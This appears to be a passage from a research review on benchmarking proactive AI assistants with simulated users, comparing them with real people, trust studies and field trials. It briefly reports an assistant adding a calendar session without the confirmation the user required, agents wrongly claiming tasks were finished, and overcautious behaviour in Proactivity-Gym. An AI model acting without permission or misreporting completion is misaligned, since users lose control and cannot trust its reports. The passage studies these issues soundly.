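| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% (68.0%) | 26.0% (32.9%) | 44.5% (74.6%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% (61.6%) | 13.5% (23.9%) | 11.5% (76.4%) |

Claude's success rate as an assistant ranges from 26.0% to 45.5% depending on which model simulates the user. That 19.5-point range is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the three large assistants when the default model, GPT-5-mini, simulates the user.

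The ranking of the assistants by success depends on which model plays the user, although Nathani and colleagues state that the order is the same with all three users. With Claude as the user, the three large assistants are within one point of each other, less than the random variation between runs. With Qwen as the user, Gemini leads Claude by 8 points, but with GPT-5-mini it trails by 10.5. Only last place, held by the small Qwen model, is the same with all three users. The ranking by acceptance is almost the same with each user, and the only change is that Qwen moves ahead of Gemini when Qwen plays the user.

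The results row labeled Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5-mini as the user, may belong to Gemini 3 Pro. It shows offers in 16.3% of turns on these 50 scenarios, compared with 19.1% for Flash on the full benchmark. The other three assistants made offers about as often on both. The 16.3% is closer to Pro's 16.5%, and most of the row's other figures are also closer to Pro's, though its acceptance rate is not. If the row is Pro's, the reversal is smaller than it looks, because Flash and Claude were level on the full benchmark. Even then, the success rates would not support a fixed ranking.

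Nathani and colleagues also report no sign that a model playing the user favours an assistant that runs on the same model, since Claude has the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user. This is weak evidence, because Claude could be the best assistant and still benefit from favouritism. Its lead in acceptance rate over the next assistant is 14.8 points when Claude plays the user, compared with 9.1 points with GPT-5-mini and 3.0 with Qwen. Any favouritism didn't help Claude reach more goals, since its lead in success rate disappears when Claude plays the user.

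When Qwen played the user, it accepted about three quarters of each assistant's offers, yet success still ranged from 11.5% to 44.5%. Checking stored data can therefore catch poor work that a lenient user has approved, but it can't correct for a user who is too strict, because the assistant never does the work that user turns down.

GPT-5-mini became the default simulated user partly because its verdicts distinguish clearly between the assistants. This makes it convenient for a benchmark, but doesn't show that it behaves like a person.

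### Real people in the customer's place

Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated user with people in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, a customer chats with a service agent that can change a company's records. The researchers kept the agent, the tasks and the automatic check the same so they could see how using human customers affected the results.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the nine groups, defined by country, age and, in the United States, dialect and race, had about 40 people. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then measured how far the simulated results were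 from the real ones:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert h_i - s_i\rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the success rate with people at difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is the share of the people's conversations at that level. The expected calibration error (ECE) for American participants was 15.1 percentage points, even though their overall success rate of 45.2% was fairly close to the simulated 50%.

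Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first gap would probably appear if the simulation were run again without any people, because the researchers used the same five runs to select the tasks and to measure simulated success, and a task that failed five times would sometimes succeed on another run. This effect pulls results towards the average, so it does not easily explain the second gap, although that gap depends on only three tasks.

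The simulation also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, which had only 22 members in that age range. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A test with one simulated user gives a single score, which hides such differences.

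The causes of failure also differed between real and simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of those with people, but only 40.0% of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them, so a developer who relied on the simulation would see too few of these problems.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models acting as simulated customers, using 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

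An attempt to return an air purifier suggests why. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode, ran into an error, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, specified a refund method without being asked, and finished in three turns.

Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into a score out of 100. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information customers give, how they seek clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two concern success rates and customers' ratings of the agent. For each behaviour that they counted, they calculated

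$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the rate among people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5-mini, PARE's default user, scored 71.5. More capable models were not reliably closer to people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, so better models alone may not close the gap.

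The same study also gives reason to doubt automatic checks on stored data. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and judged a third of those it passed as failures or only partial successes. Some people may have believed an agent that wrongly said it had finished, since they had no order page to look at. In other cases, the check may have rejected a good alternative solution or counted a correct refusal as a full success. The disagreement doesn't show which judgment was right, but it does show that a database check can't replace asking users whether they got what they wanted.

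### Does this apply to users who haven't asked for anything?

In each study, people worked with only one agent, so the results show that simulated customers distort success rates, but not that they would rank agents incorrectly. A general shift in scores is acceptable in a benchmark such as PARE-Bench if the ranking is correct.

The users in τ-bench also start the conversation. They know what they want, and much of the difficulty lies in explaining it to the agent. PARE's user barely writes to the assistant, so writing long, polite sentences does little harm there. Without style, GPT-5-mini averages 77.9 on the other five components, compared with 93.7 for people, and the gap narrows from about 21 points to 16.

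Simulated users' habit of giving too much information early may carry over to how they use a phone. A simulated user who goes straight to the right app and takes only relevant steps gives the assistant unusually clear evidence of its goal. Real people get sidetracked, for example by checking football scores, before returning to the task. The clearer evidence would make PARE easier than real use, but the instruction to be strict might make it harder, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

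People can also respond to an offer in ways that PARE's simulated user cannot. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals that assistants had made in real online chats. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them without conditions. They moved ahead with 41.3% without saying yes, and neither acknowledged nor built on 24.3%. PARE's assistant can act only after a formal acceptance, so a user who silently acted on an offer would look the same as one who ignored it. The difference may matter less in a product with an "accept" button, which people can tap without writing a reply.

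### What one unwanted action does to trust

Oh and colleagues studied reactions to proactive help more directly, with 30 students and professionals who knew language models well. Participants read logs of a user's week with an assistant and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. The assistant's work was always correct, but it only sometimes respected the user's wishes about asking first.

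In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On day 2, the assistant proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On day 4, it adds another without asking and reports this afterward. The slot was free, and the session covers the right material.

Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes went against them, but rose by only 1.27 points when an assistant that had gone against them began to respect them. When one such lapse came between two good interventions, trust was 4.43 at the start and 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the last action as entirely appropriate. These averages also include cases where the assistant kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead.

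Participants considered acting without permission a worse mistake than asking unnecessarily. When the user wanted to approve every change, participants chose an assistant that asked first but left something out over one that completed the work without asking in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had delegated the task, participants chose the assistant that respected the delegation but left something out in only 15.0% of comparisons.

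PARE's success rate would not reflect the calendar lapse, because the data are correct. Because its assistant has to ask before acting, PARE prevents this mistake and so cannot test whether an assistant would make it.

Respect for the user's wishes seemed to have much less effect on trust ratings from language models acting as judges. In Proactivity-Gym, they gave Claude Opus 5 an average trust rating of 4.25 out of 5, although it matched the user's preferred level of autonomy only about half the time. Across all runs, their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work and at only 0.23 with how well the assistant respected the user's wishes.

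This contrast is suggestive, but the people and the models rated different things. The people read logs in which the work was always correct, so the logs differed mainly in the assistant's respect for permission. The models rated simulated runs in which the work ranged from useless to good, and much of the mismatch came from excessive caution. A fairer test would give the model judges the same logs the people read.

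The study also suggests that simulated users need more responses than "accept" and "reject". Participants were willing to accept correct help that competed with the user's current task in 26.7% of cases. This rose to 97.8% if the assistant did the work overnight instead, even when the result needed correcting in the morning. A simulated user that cannot answer "later" would have to reject many offers that people would accept if the work were delayed. But the participants were imagining themselves in someone else's week and would never have to make the corrections, so they may have been more willing to accept help than real users would be.

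### Personas, fixed rules and checks against people

One response to these problems is to simulate many kinds of user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) argues that people judge proactive help by recurring criteria, such as timing, autonomy and manner, but weigh them differently. If so, a varied set of simulated users could show which assistants suit which people. The paper cites earlier simulations that reproduced people's routines and reactions to interventions, and recommends such methods especially for the early stages of research.

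Giving a model a persona does not reliably make it more lifelike. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. On 50 tasks, this brought its politeness closer to people's but made it express uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a local name and city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

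Imitating specific individuals is harder still. For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated twin of each. The twins usually matched their originals on whether to buy something, with an F1 of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Such twins might help a researcher estimate how many people would accept help with shopping, but they would be a poor guide to whether a particular user wanted the product the assistant had picked.

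Proactivity-Gym uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide whether the simulated user approves a request. The rules take into account the requested actions, the time, the persona, earlier decisions and the current level of trust. No message reaches a user who is asleep. These rules are also invented, but a researcher can read them, change one at a time, and adjust them to fit data from people. Measurements of how people lose and regain trust could provide a first estimate of how quickly the simulated user should regain it.

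Zhou and colleagues recommend a more general calibration. Researchers would use simulated users to compare many agents, have people repeat a smaller set of tasks from every domain and difficulty level, and report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions hold. PARE is well suited to this because its simulated user chooses from a list of commands that a person could also use. Having twenty people each work through a few scenarios with two or three of the assistants would give a first indication of whether GPT-5-mini accepts too much or too little.

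### Trials in everyday use

*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a field trial with real people instead of simulated users. Ten participants used Coco, a desktop assistant, during their normal computer work for one week. A thumbs-up counted as a useful suggestion, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. An F1 score based on these signals rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten participants received no helpful suggestions. A test made up of separate ten-turn episodes could not have shown that this problem was temporary. The trial had few participants, and some of the improvement may have come from people learning how to use Coco.

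Programming provides more data. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports on a live product that at first showed its suggestions immediately. Programmers accepted 4.9% of 5,460 suggestions. With a fixed delay, they accepted 15.4%, and with a delay that adapted to their behaviour, 18.6%. The three phases ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed, and chance could explain much of the last, small gain. The jump after the first delay is still strong evidence that timing matters to real users. The low rates are also a reason for caution about PARE's simulated users, who accept most offers from most assistants, although suggesting a line of code is a much smaller intervention than offering to reorganise someone's calendar.

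Ignoring help is often the easiest response. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants opened 459 of 1,100 suggestions and described continuing to type as a natural way to dismiss the rest. PARE's simulated user can also ignore an offer, but it receives every offer in full and has to consider it, while a real user may never look at it.

Tests with people can also reveal habits that an assistant learned from simulated users. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) tested three coding agents with 33 programmers. The agent trained to be proactive asked questions in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for the others. The paper notes that more questions can improve the interaction but also make it feel like more effort for users, and it attributes part of this added effort to the training simulation, which estimated user effort inaccurately.

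Trials with agents that start conversations can last longer. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) reports a 14-weekday trial of PITCH, an agent on the workplace chat service Slack that started a conversation each morning about the day's plans and another each evening to look back on the day. The researchers analysed these conversations separately from the interviews, so they could study how people behaved with the agent apart from what they later said about it.

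Field trials lack the control that makes PARE useful. Researchers can't reset a participant's day and rerun it with a different assistant, and few people would let them inspect a whole calendar and inbox to check the results. Missed needs are also hard to count. In Coco's trial, a need went unrecorded if neither Coco nor the participant noticed it.
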